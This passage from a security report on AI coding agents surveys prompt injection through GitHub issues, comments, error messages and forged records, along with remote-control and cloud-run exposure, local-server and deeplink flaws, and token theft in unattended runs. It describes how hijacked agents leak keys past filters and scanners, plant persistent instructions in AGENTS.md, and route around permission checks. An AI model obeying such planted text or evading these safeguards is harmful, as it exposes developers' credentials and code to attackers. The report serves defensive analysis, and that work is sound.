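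The 0DIN attack shows the same problem in plain language. Its error message states that the project isn't ready and gives the command to prepare it. Legitimate software often produces similar messages, so a filter that removed every message recommending a command would also remove installation guides and most useful error messages, which the agent needs to do its work. A filter also can't detect the attack from the command's wording, because the harm is in what the command later downloads.

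NVIDIA's experiments with Cursor fit this explanation, since the agent refused an openly suspicious command but installed a package with a hidden one. Similarly, when a maintainer of the testing tool jqwik added text telling agents to delete the project's tests and code, Claude Code detected it. The AI Now Institute contrasts that blunt instruction with its own disguised one. When it asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the altered library contained any prompt injection, neither found any.

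Attackers can also adjust their text until it works. In a lab test, Tenet had one agent devise an attack on another, and each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept.

Removing the punctuation that makes forgeries possible works better. When Choi and colleagues stripped it from untrusted text, forgeries in structured records succeeded at most 3% of the time. But the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

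Checking the agent's proposed action instead of the incoming text also did little. AlignmentCheck, another tool from Meta, compares each action with the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the correct reason for only one referral. The other 13 warnings would have led the person to look for the wrong problem.

### What vendors can patch

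The vendors disagree over whose flaw this is. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to fix the problem at its root, calling it "technically not defensible", and instead added a filter for one specific attack text. An attacker can get around the filter by changing the text. CPO Magazine adds that Sentry recommends middleware (software between its service and the agent) and that Tenet has released a free configuration for this.

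Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports from Choi and colleagues, who describe no fixes. According to the AI Now Institute, Friendly Fire falls outside the disclosure policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the institute informed both companies anyway.

Vendors can patch the part of the problem that lies in the harness. In its August research, Tenet also found a flaw in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, that could send data to an outside server. Anthropic fixed it without issuing a CVE. Flaws like this are in ordinary code, so a new version can remove them completely.

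Harness makers can also make forgery harder. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, resisted the fake-button attack because it gives the items on a page random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. Approval prompts could also be more informative. The one in Anthropic's Claude in Chrome showed that the agent was about to click on a website, but not which button it would click. For GitHub comments, a harness could check authors' roles in ordinary code and pass the model only what maintainers wrote, so the model never has to work out who wrote a comment.

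Choi and colleagues measured how well several such designs stopped forged data, and how many harmless tasks the agent could still complete.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules on what each tool may do | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

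Random labels added little overhead and protected individual facts, such as a sender's name. But an attacker could still add a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as payments to be totalled. The method also works only on data with labelled fields, so it can't protect a plain-text file such as a project's documentation.

Strict tracking marked data from outsiders and restricted what the agent could do with anything derived from it. This stopped every attack, but the design also prevented the agent from finishing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A less strict version let 23.1% of attacks through, which Choi and colleagues traced to a fixable programming error that lost some of the marks.

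Developers can't patch the model in the same way, because training only changes how likely it is to confuse instructions, trusted facts and strangers' text. Tenet and the AI Now Institute both conclude that no fix to the model will solve this. They are right that no one can promise a model without the flaw, but the risk can still fall a lot. GPT-5.2's 0.2% rate against planted instructions shows how much training can achieve against a known kind of attack, and training on forged records might bring a similar improvement.

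The AI Now Institute advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to let any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. That may be a reasonable restriction for a power company or a hospital. For most software teams it would rule out normal use of coding agents, since almost every project includes code and documentation from strangers. NVIDIA's advice to "assume prompt injection" is easier to apply widely. Designers should plan as if an attacker controls whatever the model proposes, and limit what a proposal can do once the harness accepts it.

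## What is exposed when an agent is driven from afar or runs in the cloud?

An attacker can also reach a coding agent through the connections that let its user work remotely. When a developer uses a phone or browser to control a session on their own computer, their vendor account can be used to control that computer. Running the agent in the cloud instead puts credentials for accessing the code on a machine the vendor operates.

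### How the two designs work

When a developer turns on Remote Control in Claude Code, the program on their machine registers with Anthropic's servers and repeatedly checks them for work. A message typed on a phone goes to Anthropic, which passes it to the program. According to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*, the program makes only outgoing connections and never opens a port to accept incoming ones. The link uses several short-lived credentials, each for a single purpose.

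As of May 2026, the feature was available on all plans as a research preview, but an administrator had to enable it on Team and Enterprise plans. Before using the feature, the developer must accept workspace trust for the folder. In server mode, one process can handle up to 32 sessions at once by default, and the sandbox is off unless the developer turns it on.

OpenAI released its equivalent, Codex Remote, to every paid ChatGPT plan on 25 June 2026, with Mac and Windows computers as hosts (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Remote GA*). The host is the computer that does the work. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, the phone supplies prompts and approvals, and the host supplies everything else, including files, credentials, plugins and any signed-in websites Codex can use there. A host may also be connected to another machine over SSH, and the phone can then direct work on that machine too.

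A cloud-run agent starts from a copy of the project. For each Codex cloud task, OpenAI creates a container, an isolated environment that clones the repository and logs in to GitHub with a short-lived token. A setup script installs what the project needs before the agent begins. A person or a timer can start the task. The container can't access files on the developer's laptop, but it may hold secrets that the developer has stored for it.

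| What the design adds | Remote control | Cloud-run agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account access | Whoever signs in may be able to steer a session on the developer's machine | Whoever signs in may be able to start tasks on connected repositories |
| Session tokens | They connect the host and the phone to the vendor | They let tools on the laptop start tasks and fetch results |
| Relay servers | They carry prompts, output and approvals | None, because the session already runs at the vendor |
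| Local listening ports | None in Claude Code's Remote Control, though other parts of a harness may open some | None on the laptop |
| Repository credentials | No new copies, because the session uses those on the host | A GitHub token and any stored secrets, on the vendor's machine |

Some products combine local control with remote execution. Anthropic's *SSH remote sessions in Claude Desktop on 3P* describes a setup in which the app window stays on the user's device while Claude Code runs on another machine, reached over SSH. Claude Desktop sends that machine the credential for using the model, so whoever administers the machine may be able to copy the credential.

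### What a stolen account can do

Someone who steals an ordinary chatbot account can read its conversations and use up its allowance. If remote control is on and the host is awake, the thief may also be able to instruct an agent that can access the developer's SSH keys and cloud tokens.

Approval prompts do little to stop this. An outsider can't answer a prompt that appears only on the developer's own screen, but in remote control the answer can come from another device. Holmwood (2026), in *All Your Claude Are Belong To Us*, analyzed Claude Code's remote protocol for the security company Origin and found that Claude Code sends its permission requests to the controlling server and accepts the reply. The server can also switch the session to bypass mode. An attacker who controls the session can therefore request a command and approve it. Limits that the host enforces, such as a sandbox, are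 more useful because they don't depend on who answers the prompt.

OpenAI requires several checks before a phone can be paired with a host. The phone must scan a QR code displayed on the host and use the same account and workspace. Its user must also complete any extra login checks the account requires, so a stolen password alone shouldn't be enough to pair a new phone. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Remote Control and Mobile Pairing* (2026), users of Codex CLI 0.137 or later can also list the devices that control a machine and revoke their access.

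Anyone signed in to the developer's account can open a Claude Code session from a list on Anthropic's website. The QR code is only a shortcut to the session's address, and Anthropic's instructions include no separate step for approving a new device. A thief with a stolen login may therefore need little else to get into a session. By default, a session is listed only if the developer has turned on Remote Control for it, but one setting turns it on for every interactive session, which gives a thief many more sessions to open.

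Anthropic requires a full login to set up Remote Control and rejects API keys and tokens that only permit use of the model. But full logins can leak too. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) explains that changing one address setting makes Claude Code send its sign-in token to another server. Companies use this setting legitimately to route traffic through their own gateways. Anthropic's fix for CVE-2026-21852 holds requests back until the user trusts a project, so it doesn't help if the user trusts a malicious project or if something else on the machine changes the address. What a thief could do with a stolen sign-in token depends on what Anthropic's servers allow.

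### What encryption protects

In June 2026, OpenAI made Codex CLI's remote-control connection more secure. Before version 0.136.0, the connection carried the user's ChatGPT access token. Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI v0.136 Security Hardening* that it now carries a short-lived token issued for remote control, so a thief who intercepts the token gains less.

Version 0.141.0 followed on 18 June. *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that "remote executors now use authenticated, end-to-end encrypted Noise relay channels". A remote executor is a machine that runs commands for a Codex session on another machine, and Noise is a public framework for building encrypted connections. End-to-end encryption means that the relay server can't read the messages it passes on. The quoted sentence doesn't mention the link from a phone.

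Anthropic's Remote Control traffic travels through its API with the same encryption as any Claude Code session. The encryption protects messages on their way to and from Anthropic, but Anthropic's servers still handle them. Users already rely on those servers for the model's replies, which reduces the additional trust that Remote Control requires. An attacker who took over the servers could make the model propose harmful commands in an ordinary session, and with Remote Control could also approve them.

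None of this encryption stops an account thief, who connects as an authorised user.

### Pointing Claude Code at another server

Holmwood also found an undocumented option that let an attacker point Claude Code at a server other than Anthropic's. Every installation included the option, even where administrators had left Remote Control off. Holmwood built a replacement server that could send prompts and approve the agent's actions. Anthropic closed the report because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the machine.

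Anthropic was right that this crosses no new boundary, since someone who can decide how Claude Code starts can usually read the developer's SSH keys directly. Holmwood is concerned that such an intruder then gains control of a program the company already trusts, which takes requests in plain language and connects out in a way that many networks allow. A successful prompt injection could also last longer. Normally the attacker has to plan the whole attack in advance and hide it in a text, but if that text persuaded the agent to start a session controlled by the attacker's server, the attacker could continue interactively. The harness would first have to permit the command that starts the session, and Holmwood didn't report a success rate for this route.

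By early May, newer versions accepted only a fixed list of Anthropic addresses and required an encrypted connection. In a follow-up to *All Your Claude Are Belong To Us*, Kaplan (2026), also at Origin, considers this a weak boundary because the check runs on the machine that the attacker already controls, and describes ways around it. The restriction should still stop the simplest attempts. A company that wants more protection can monitor from outside the program for connections to unknown servers, as Holmwood recommends. Origin has some interest in publicizing the problem because it built remote control of Claude Code into its own tool, Praxis, but Anthropic's change supports the original finding.

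### How a web page can reach a program on the same machine

Claude Code's Remote Control opens no port, but other parts of a harness may. An editor extension, for instance, has to exchange messages with the agent in the terminal. Such programs usually listen on localhost, an address that only the machine itself can reach. Requests from the same machine can still be unsafe, because a web browser also runs there and executes code from the sites its user visits.

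Browsers generally prevent a page on one site from reading another site's data. They don't apply the same restriction to WebSockets, which are two-way connections between a page and a server. A page can therefore try to connect to a program on localhost, so the program has to block unwanted connections itself. It can require a secret that the page doesn't have, or refuse connections that the browser labels as coming from a website.

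Claude Code's extensions for Visual Studio Code and other editors did neither before version 1.0.24. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) reports that any malicious page a developer visited could connect to the extension, read files on the machine and run code in a notebook (a document that contains executable code) in the editor. The extension changed its port number, but a page could try many. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

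Anthropic fixed it in June 2025 by requiring a secret stored in a file on the machine. The terminal program can read the file, but a web page can't. Anthropic also withdrew the vulnerable versions and set the extension to update automatically, although developers had to restart the extension or their editor before the fix took effect.

Other harnesses made the same mistake. Vaughan compares it with CVE-2026-44211, a flaw in the coding agent Cline with a severity score of 9.6. A web page could take over Cline's terminal through a local server that never checked where connections came from. In version 0.136.0, released on 1 June 2026, OpenAI made Codex's exec-server, which runs commands for a session, refuse connections labelled as coming from a browser. Vaughan presents this as a precaution and cites no attack on Codex. The same release stopped Codex's command for displaying changes from running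 Git programs chosen by the repository, a problem similar to the start-up flaws in other harnesses.

Codex also has an app server that lets other programs control it. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists several kinds of token that the server can require from those programs. OpenAI separately warns users not to expose the server directly on a shared or public network, and recommends a VPN for reaching a remote machine.

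### ClawJacked: when a password isn't enough

OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that developers run on their own computers and connect to their messages, calendars and tools. Its local server required a password or token, but Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) shows how a web page could still take control of the agent, an attack known as ClawJacked.

The server normally limited wrong password guesses and asked the user to confirm new devices, but it exempted localhost from the limit and approved devices there automatically. A malicious page could therefore guess the password at hundreds of attempts per second, register itself as a trusted device and give the agent orders. Oasis carried out the whole attack in a test. With that control, an attacker could have searched the developer's messages for keys or run commands on any connected device.

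Oasis describes the flaw as open to any website, but the attack worked only if the password was guessable. A list of common passwords would last less than a second. At 500 guesses a second, trying every eight-character password made of random lowercase letters and digits would take

36⁸ ÷ 500 ≈ 5.6 billion seconds,

or about 179 years. The long random token that OpenClaw offered as an alternative would have been safer still. Most people don't choose random passwords, though, and the missing limit made their ordinary ones almost useless.

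OpenClaw's volunteer developers rated the flaw high severity and fixed it within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. Oasis sells software for managing what agents can access.

### A link that changed Claude Code's settings

A web page can also reach a local program through a deeplink, a link that opens an application. Claude Code's deeplinks can start a session with a prompt already filled in.

Before version 2.1.118 of Claude Code, a malicious link could run an attacker's command on the developer's machine. At startup, Claude Code searched the text it had received for settings without checking which parts were meant to be settings. An attacker could therefore hide settings in the part of the link meant for the prompt, and those settings could define a hook that ran the command when the session began.

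The researcher Joernchen of 0day.click disclosed the flaw on 12 May 2026, after Anthropic had fixed it, according to VPN Central's *Claude Code RCE flaw let malicious deeplinks run commands on developer machines*. The security company Aikido lists every version up to 2.1.117 as affected and rates the flaw high risk. The attack didn't need to fool the model, so ordinary code can fix the flaw completely, as it can with SQL injection.

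### A branch name that exposed GitHub tokens

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex had a similar flaw, but the attacker's command ran on OpenAI's machines. BeyondTrust, which sells identity and access security, found that Codex inserted the name of a Git branch into a command while setting up a task. A branch is a separate line of work on a project, and whoever creates it chooses the name. Codex didn't check the name properly, so an attacker could write one that ran commands in the container before the agent started its task.

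The container held a GitHub token. In tests, BeyondTrust's researchers extracted the token through the task's output or a network request (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds*, 2026). They could also disguise the malicious name so that Codex's interface didn't show the commands.

One malicious branch name could affect everyone who used Codex on that branch. MEA Tech Watch's *AI Coding Agent Flaw Exposed*, which carries BeyondTrust's announcement, stresses that the impact went beyond a single user. The attacker needed permission to add a branch to the repository, which outsiders usually lack, so an attack would more likely start from a colleague's stolen account than from a stranger's comment. But the attacker could then gain much more access than that colleague had. By default, the Codex connection to GitHub had broad permissions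 covering repositories, automated workflows and, once an organisation had authorised it, private resources, according to hasamba's summary in *AI Security*.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the GitHub token expired quickly, but that BeyondTrust automated the theft so that it could use each token in time. A short lifetime helps much more against a thief who finds an old token in a log than against a program that steals a token and uses it within seconds.

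BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI issued a first fix a week later. A second fix, on 22 January, dealt with branch names, which suggests that the first had left a gap. OpenAI completed the repair on 30 January, 45 days after the report, by tightening the handling of commands again and reducing what the GitHub token could access. BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March, after OpenAI had fixed all the reported problems. The coverage contains no reports of theft by real attackers.

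The last change, giving the token fewer permissions, reduces the damage from any attack that reaches the container, while better checks on branch names stop only one attack. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the same mistake would have exposed only the stand-in for the real GitHub token, although the attacker could still have misused the session's own access to the repository.

### Comparing the risks

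It is usually safer to open an unfamiliar project with an agent that runs in the cloud, because a malicious hook or installation script would run in the vendor's container, where it couldn't reach the developer's SSH keys or personal files. Remote control doesn't provide this protection, because the agent still runs on the developer's machine.

That advantage shrinks if the container's token covers much more than the current project. A container opened to inspect one stranger's code could then give an attacker access to a company's private repositories. Restricting the GitHub connection to the repositories the agent needs is therefore as important as isolating the machine. Developers should also keep production passwords out of the container's stored secrets, since tests rarely need them.

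The cloud also concentrates risk, because a flaw in the vendor's setup process can expose many customers' tokens, while a flaw like the deeplink one has to be exploited one machine at a time. But OpenAI could repair its containers for everyone at once, whereas the deeplink fix protected only people who had installed the new version of Claude Code.

A developer's laptop can still expose data from an agent that runs in the cloud. VPN Central's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* reports that someone who stole the Codex session tokens stored on a developer's machine could use them to fetch past tasks and extract GitHub tokens from the containers' logs. An infected laptop could therefore expose repositories that the developer had never copied to it.

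Remote control keeps the repository on the developer's machine, though the code that the model reads goes to the vendor, as in any session. Its particular weakness is that an attacker who takes over the developer's account may be able to control the agent. Strong login checks, a short list of paired devices and turning the feature off after use make a takeover less likely or less harmful. OpenAI also suggests a dedicated, always-on Mac as a host for long jobs. An attacker with the account could reach that machine at any hour, but it can be safer than the developer's everyday laptop if it holds only the projects and credentials that the agent needs.

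## What changes when an agent runs on a timer or an event with nobody watching?

An unattended run is a session started by a timer, an event or another program, with no person present to answer questions. Only rules, a classifier or a sandbox set up beforehand can block a command during the run, whereas a developer steering a session from a phone can still refuse one.

Most published evidence concerns agents triggered by GitHub events. These often run in public projects, where outsiders can see the configuration and post text for the agent to read. Researchers have published much less about agents that run on timers, so concerns about them rest mainly on vendors' descriptions of the features.

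### What starts a run and what it can use

Claude Code has two kinds of scheduled task. A desktop task runs on the developer's machine, only while the app is open and the computer is awake, according to Anthropic. A cloud task runs on Anthropic's machines, so the developer's laptop can be closed. It can start on a schedule, after a GitHub event such as a new pull request, or when another program sends a web request with the task's own token. Anthropic launched cloud tasks on 14 April 2026 under the name "routines". Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes them as replacing the timers and servers that developers had been managing themselves.

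OpenAI's *Automations* describes a similar Codex app feature that runs recurring jobs in the developer's projects with their usual sandbox settings. Cursor's *Automations* run in a cloud sandbox and respond to timers and to events in GitHub, Slack and other services.

A repository event or a timer can also start an agent inside GitHub Actions, where a job may hold cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens (Microsoft, 2026).

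| Feature | What starts a run | Credentials within reach | When the agent would normally ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code desktop task | A timer, while the app is open | Whatever the developer's account can use on that machine | In a mode that asks, the run stalls unless a saved approval covers the action |
| Claude Code cloud task | A timer, a GitHub event or a web request | The developer's GitHub access, connected services and stored values | A classifier usually decides, but some actions make the run wait for an answer |
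| Codex automation | A timer, while the app is open | Files and plugins that the sandbox settings permit | The action fails, if the organisation permits runs without questions |
| Cursor automation | A timer or an event | MCP servers that the developer has configured | Cursor's launch note mentions no approval step |
| Agent in GitHub Actions | A repository event or a timer | The job's GitHub token, the model's API key and any other secrets in the job | Settings chosen in advance allow or refuse the action |

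In April, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described cloud tasks that ran without approval prompts. By November, new runs started in auto mode where it was available. If auto mode's classifier blocks too many actions, a prompt now appears in the run's session and stays there until someone answers it.

### Nobody can refuse an action

A run that stalls on a permission prompt is harmless but gets nothing done, so developers have a reason to remove the prompts. For desktop tasks, Anthropic recommends first starting the task by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs skip most of them. The developer has seen how the agent handled the current input, but the approvals also cover future input. Allow rules from the developer's general settings apply too. The task's page lists its saved approvals and lets the developer revoke them, which is easier than searching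 a settings file.

A scheduled run may not happen at the expected time. If the computer is asleep when a task is due, Claude Desktop starts one catch-up run after the computer wakes, so a task set for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m.

When a Codex automation tries something its sandbox doesn't permit, such as using the network, the call usually fails with an error instead of stalling the run. This protection is gone if the developer has chosen full access. OpenAI warns that Codex may then change files, run commands and use the network without asking.

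A person can still check the results afterwards, but not every design includes that step. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Automations as Lightweight CI*, points out that output from automations in the Codex app is meant for human review, while output from `codex exec` is meant for another program. The run history in Claude Code's cloud tasks is a poor substitute for a review because a run counts as "succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure. An agent that followed a stranger's instructions and finished normally could therefore have the same status as one that did its job. Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to learn what happened.

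Anthropic lets the stored prompt assign the agent a task, but the prompt can't count as consent to a particular action during the run. This guards against a known weakness of the classifier, which can infer more consent than the user's words give.

### Credentials must be ready in advance

An unattended agent needs credentials that work whenever its trigger fires, because nobody is there to log in to a service when a task calls for it. The agent holds those credentials even in runs that don't need them.

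Claude Code's cloud tasks have access to all of the developer's connected services by default. The agent can read from and write to those services, and its commits and messages appear under the developer's name. Unless the developer removes the extra connections, a task that only needs to label issues may also be able to send Slack messages as the developer.

Microsoft's research shows how hard it is to keep an agent away from a secret on the same machine. Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions, could isolate shell commands and remove secrets from their environment. But the tool for reading files ran outside that isolation, so a hijacked agent could read the API key the harness was using. In a lab test, Microsoft also had the model alter the key so that GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets didn't recognise it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April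 2026, and six days later Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in Claude Code 2.1.128. Microsoft has a commercial interest here, because it sells security products and owns GitHub, whose Agentic Workflows it recommends as a defence, but Anthropic's fix supports the finding.

Some triggers need their own credential, such as the token for a cloud task's web address. Anyone who obtains that token can start the task and attach text to it. Anthropic limits the damage by giving each task a separate token that can do nothing else. It also labels the attached text as untrusted data, which the agent should ignore unless the stored prompt tells it to use that text. A task that investigates alerts has to use the attached text, so its safety again depends on how the model handles untrusted text.

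### An attacker can plant text and wait

To attack an interactive session, an outsider needs a developer to ask the agent to read a page containing the attacker's text. An event trigger removes that need, because posting an issue can start the run. A timer gives the attacker less control over when the agent reads the text, but a nightly job that processes new issues will read it by morning.

Attackers can also test attacks on a copy of a project. Microsoft found a malicious issue in a fork (a separate copy) of a large open-source documentation project, where an agent handled new issues automatically. The issue looked like a feature request, and it led the agent to add hidden code to a documentation page. If someone had merged the change, the page would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to find out which text worked before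 trying it elsewhere.

Repeated attempts can make even a low success rate useful. Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude models in auto mode were consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt. An attacker who posts one issue before each run of a weeknight job gets about 260 attempts a year. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

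1 − (1 − p)²⁶⁰,

which is about 65% for p = 0.4% and 10% for p = 0.04%. The 65% is a pessimistic figure, since 0.4% was an upper limit and repeated attempts are rarely independent. Someone might also notice a year of strange issues, though the attacker can spread them over several accounts.

A check on who wrote the text can also fail if the text changes after the run is triggered. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack by someone who can edit issues but can't start Claude. The attacker waits for a trusted user's issue to start a run, then edits the issue before Claude reads it. The check passes because the issue came from a trusted user, even though Claude reads the attacker's text. A harness could prevent this by saving the text when the run is triggered and giving the agent only that copy.

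### One run can leave instructions for the next

An injected instruction usually stops working when the session ends, but it may survive in notes or files the agent keeps for later runs.

Cursor gives its automations a memory tool so that agents can learn from past runs. Codex's thread automations return to the same conversation at intervals and keep its context. Other Codex automations start fresh, but one of OpenAI's suggested jobs reads the past day's sessions and updates the agent's skills, which are stored instructions it can use in later work. If a planted instruction in one of those sessions looked like a useful tip, the job could copy it into a skill. In OpenAI's example, the agent decides which updates are worthwhile.

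Claude Code's cloud tasks are less exposed to this because a run normally starts a new session with a fresh copy of the repository. By default, the agent pushes its changes to a separate branch, so a planted file would reach the next run only after someone merged it. Desktop tasks work in the developer's own folder, where changes persist between runs, unless the developer chooses an isolated copy. The task's prompt is also a file on the developer's machine, and any edit to it takes effect on the next run.

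Attackers have good reason to target AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex and other agents load from a project. *IssueTrojanBench*, by Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University, contains 696 malicious variants of six issues from two open-source Python projects, SymPy and requests. Attacks that targeted AGENTS.md succeeded 79% of the time, according to Vaughan (2026). The benchmark simulates a developer asking an agent to fix an issue, so it doesn't measure attacks on timed jobs. But if an agent changes its instruction file at a stranger's request, the change can affect every later run that loads the file.

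### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own projects

On 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee demonstrated at the Black Hat conference that a stranger could open a GitHub issue and gain access to secrets held by coding agents in build systems. Meged targeted the repositories where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their own agents. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he used the vendors' default configurations, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's settings.

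Meged found the same kind of mistake in all three products. One part of the harness marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark when doing something more powerful.

Claude Code's harness applied 23 tests to each shell command, but first it removed some text that the shell would treat as plain data. Git then used part of the removed text as the name of a program to run. Because the tests had not covered that text, the attacker's code ran on the build machine.

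Anthropic responded by removing the agent's shell access. Meged then extracted secrets through read commands that needed no approval, and found a third route after another patch. Claude Code let the agent fetch pages without approval from huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. A hijacked agent could use the site's public download counters to leak an API key one character at a time.

OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that the third flaw arose because Claude Code had approved the whole site, including pages an attacker controlled. The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. Anthropic gave it a severity score of 6.0, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.1. The two scores use different versions of the CVSS system, so 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*,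 cautions against comparing them directly. Anthropic points out that an attacker must first get untrusted content into Claude's context. That requirement makes an attack harder on a developer's laptop, but an agent that sorts public issues reads untrusted content in every run.

Gemini CLI had an allowlist of tools the agent could use, but the harness checked it only when registering the tools and didn't enforce it when the model called them. So in a mode that approves everything automatically, any command the model issued would run. A separate flaw, CVE-2026-12537, let a malicious settings file run a command on the host machine before the sandbox had started. It received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

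OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) contains Google's advisory on Gemini CLI's allowlist and workspace trust. In unattended runs, Gemini CLI had trusted the project folder automatically because no user was there to decide. Google fixed the problems in version 0.39.1 and changed how such runs establish trust, even though this could break existing workflows.

Another security company, Pillar Security, had independently found a similar route. It reported the problem to Google on 16 April and demonstrated a full attack on the Gemini CLI repository four days later, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. Pillar used stolen credentials to start other automated jobs and gained permission to change Gemini CLI's code. An attacker could have used that permission to send malicious code to people who install the tool. Google released the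 fix by 24 April. A 24 June assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists no known exploitation but classifies attacks as automatable.

OpenAI's repository ran Codex twice within one job, in the same folder. The second run was a fallback that started when the first run's output failed a format check. A hijacked first run could write an AGENTS.md file, which the second run then loaded as its own instructions. OpenAI now puts the two runs in separate jobs, with a read-only sandbox and fewer system privileges. It also advises users to treat instruction files in a repository as untrusted and to make Codex the last step of a job.

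### What the vendors called intended

OpenAI issued no CVE for the Codex finding. According to Novee, OpenAI maintained that the sandbox had behaved exactly as documented. That is a reasonable defence of the sandbox, which was allowed to let the agent write in its folder, but the workflow mistakenly reused that folder as if its contents were still clean. A company that copied the workflow can't fix the flaw by updating Codex, and a scanner that searches for known CVEs won't find it. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable.

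Witts writes that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities. But according to 송, the first Claude Code route has neither a CVE nor a published version that fixes it. Claude Code users can't tell from a version number whether Anthropic has repaired the command check or only changed its own workflow.

Anthropic's much-quoted reply that Claude Code worked "as designed" concerned a different report, in which the researcher Kevin Breen found that a malicious pull request could start a program on a developer's machine if the developer had already trusted the repository. That dispute is about workspace trust. Anthropic patched the flaw from Novee's work that received a CVE.

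Novee's demonstrations show that these routes worked in real projects, but they don't provide a success rate. They also show that patching one route at a time wasn't enough. Anthropic closed two routes, and Meged found another because the agent still read strangers' text while it held a secret.

### How Comment and Control differs

In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan showed that instructions in GitHub pull request titles, issues or comments could make agents reveal their credentials. Guan called the technique Comment and Control. According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, it affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Anthropic rated the vulnerability in its own tool critical.

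The attacker could retrieve the stolen secrets through a GitHub comment or commit, so they needed no outside server that egress controls could block. Novee's third Claude Code route had a similar advantage because it used a website that Claude Code had already approved.

Guan's work mainly shows what a hijacked agent can do with access it already has. Novee also found errors in the checks that were supposed to limit that access. A vendor can completely fix a faulty allowlist or command check, but an agent that can read a key and post a public comment remains dangerous even if every check works. Aikido had earlier confirmed the same basic pattern in GitHub Actions, under the name PromptPwnd, and found it in workflows already in use. Comment and Control therefore mainly showed that three major products still allowed a known attack.

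### Checking who starts the agent

RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found a gap in the check that Claude Code Action used to let only trusted people start the agent. One mode confirmed that a real user had started the run, but the mode for automated jobs didn't, so an outsider could start workflows with untrusted text.

Anthropic's own workflow for sorting issues was vulnerable. It also posted summaries of the agent's work publicly, which an attacker could use to get data out. Other projects that had copied Anthropic's example had the same weakness. The Hacker News advises updating to version 1.0.94 of the action and then reviewing every workflow that outsiders or bots can start. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, RyotaK has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system. This suggests that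 a project shouldn't rely on that system alone.

Pull requests need particular care because they can bring their own settings. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) reports that Claude Code Action loaded a project's MCP configuration from the proposed version of the code. Anyone who opened a pull request could therefore make the build machine run a program of their choice and expose the machine's secrets. Claude Code's cloud tasks also start from the proposed version when a pull request in the task's main repository triggers them. The developer can limit which pull requests trigger a task, for example by requiring a label that a maintainer adds after a first look.

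### Example: a nightly job that reads public issues

One of Anthropic's suggested cloud tasks runs every weeknight. It reads the issues opened since the last run, labels them, assigns owners and posts a summary to Slack. If a developer sets this up for a public project and keeps the default connections, the task could have much more access than it needs.

| | Default connections | Narrower design |
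|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Strangers' issues and the project's code | The same text, with hidden passages removed |
| Permissions | The developer's GitHub access and every connected service | A read-only token for this public repository, with no other services |
| Outputs | Labels, assignments, Slack messages, code branches and anything else the connected services accept | A short list of proposed labels and owners, and a plain-text summary |
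| Who publishes | The agent | A separate program that checks the list and holds the tokens needed to publish |

An attacker posts an issue containing malicious instructions on Tuesday afternoon, and the agent reads and follows them at 2 a.m. With the default connections, the agent might copy information from a private repository into a public issue, or send the developer's colleagues a convincing message with a malicious link. The task's permissions wouldn't block either action, though auto mode's classifier could.

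In the narrower design, the agent can't read private repositories or post anything itself. It hands its list to a publishing program, which is ordinary code with no language model. The program accepts only existing labels, approved owners and issues from the current batch. It also limits the summary's length and removes links before sending the summary to one Slack channel.

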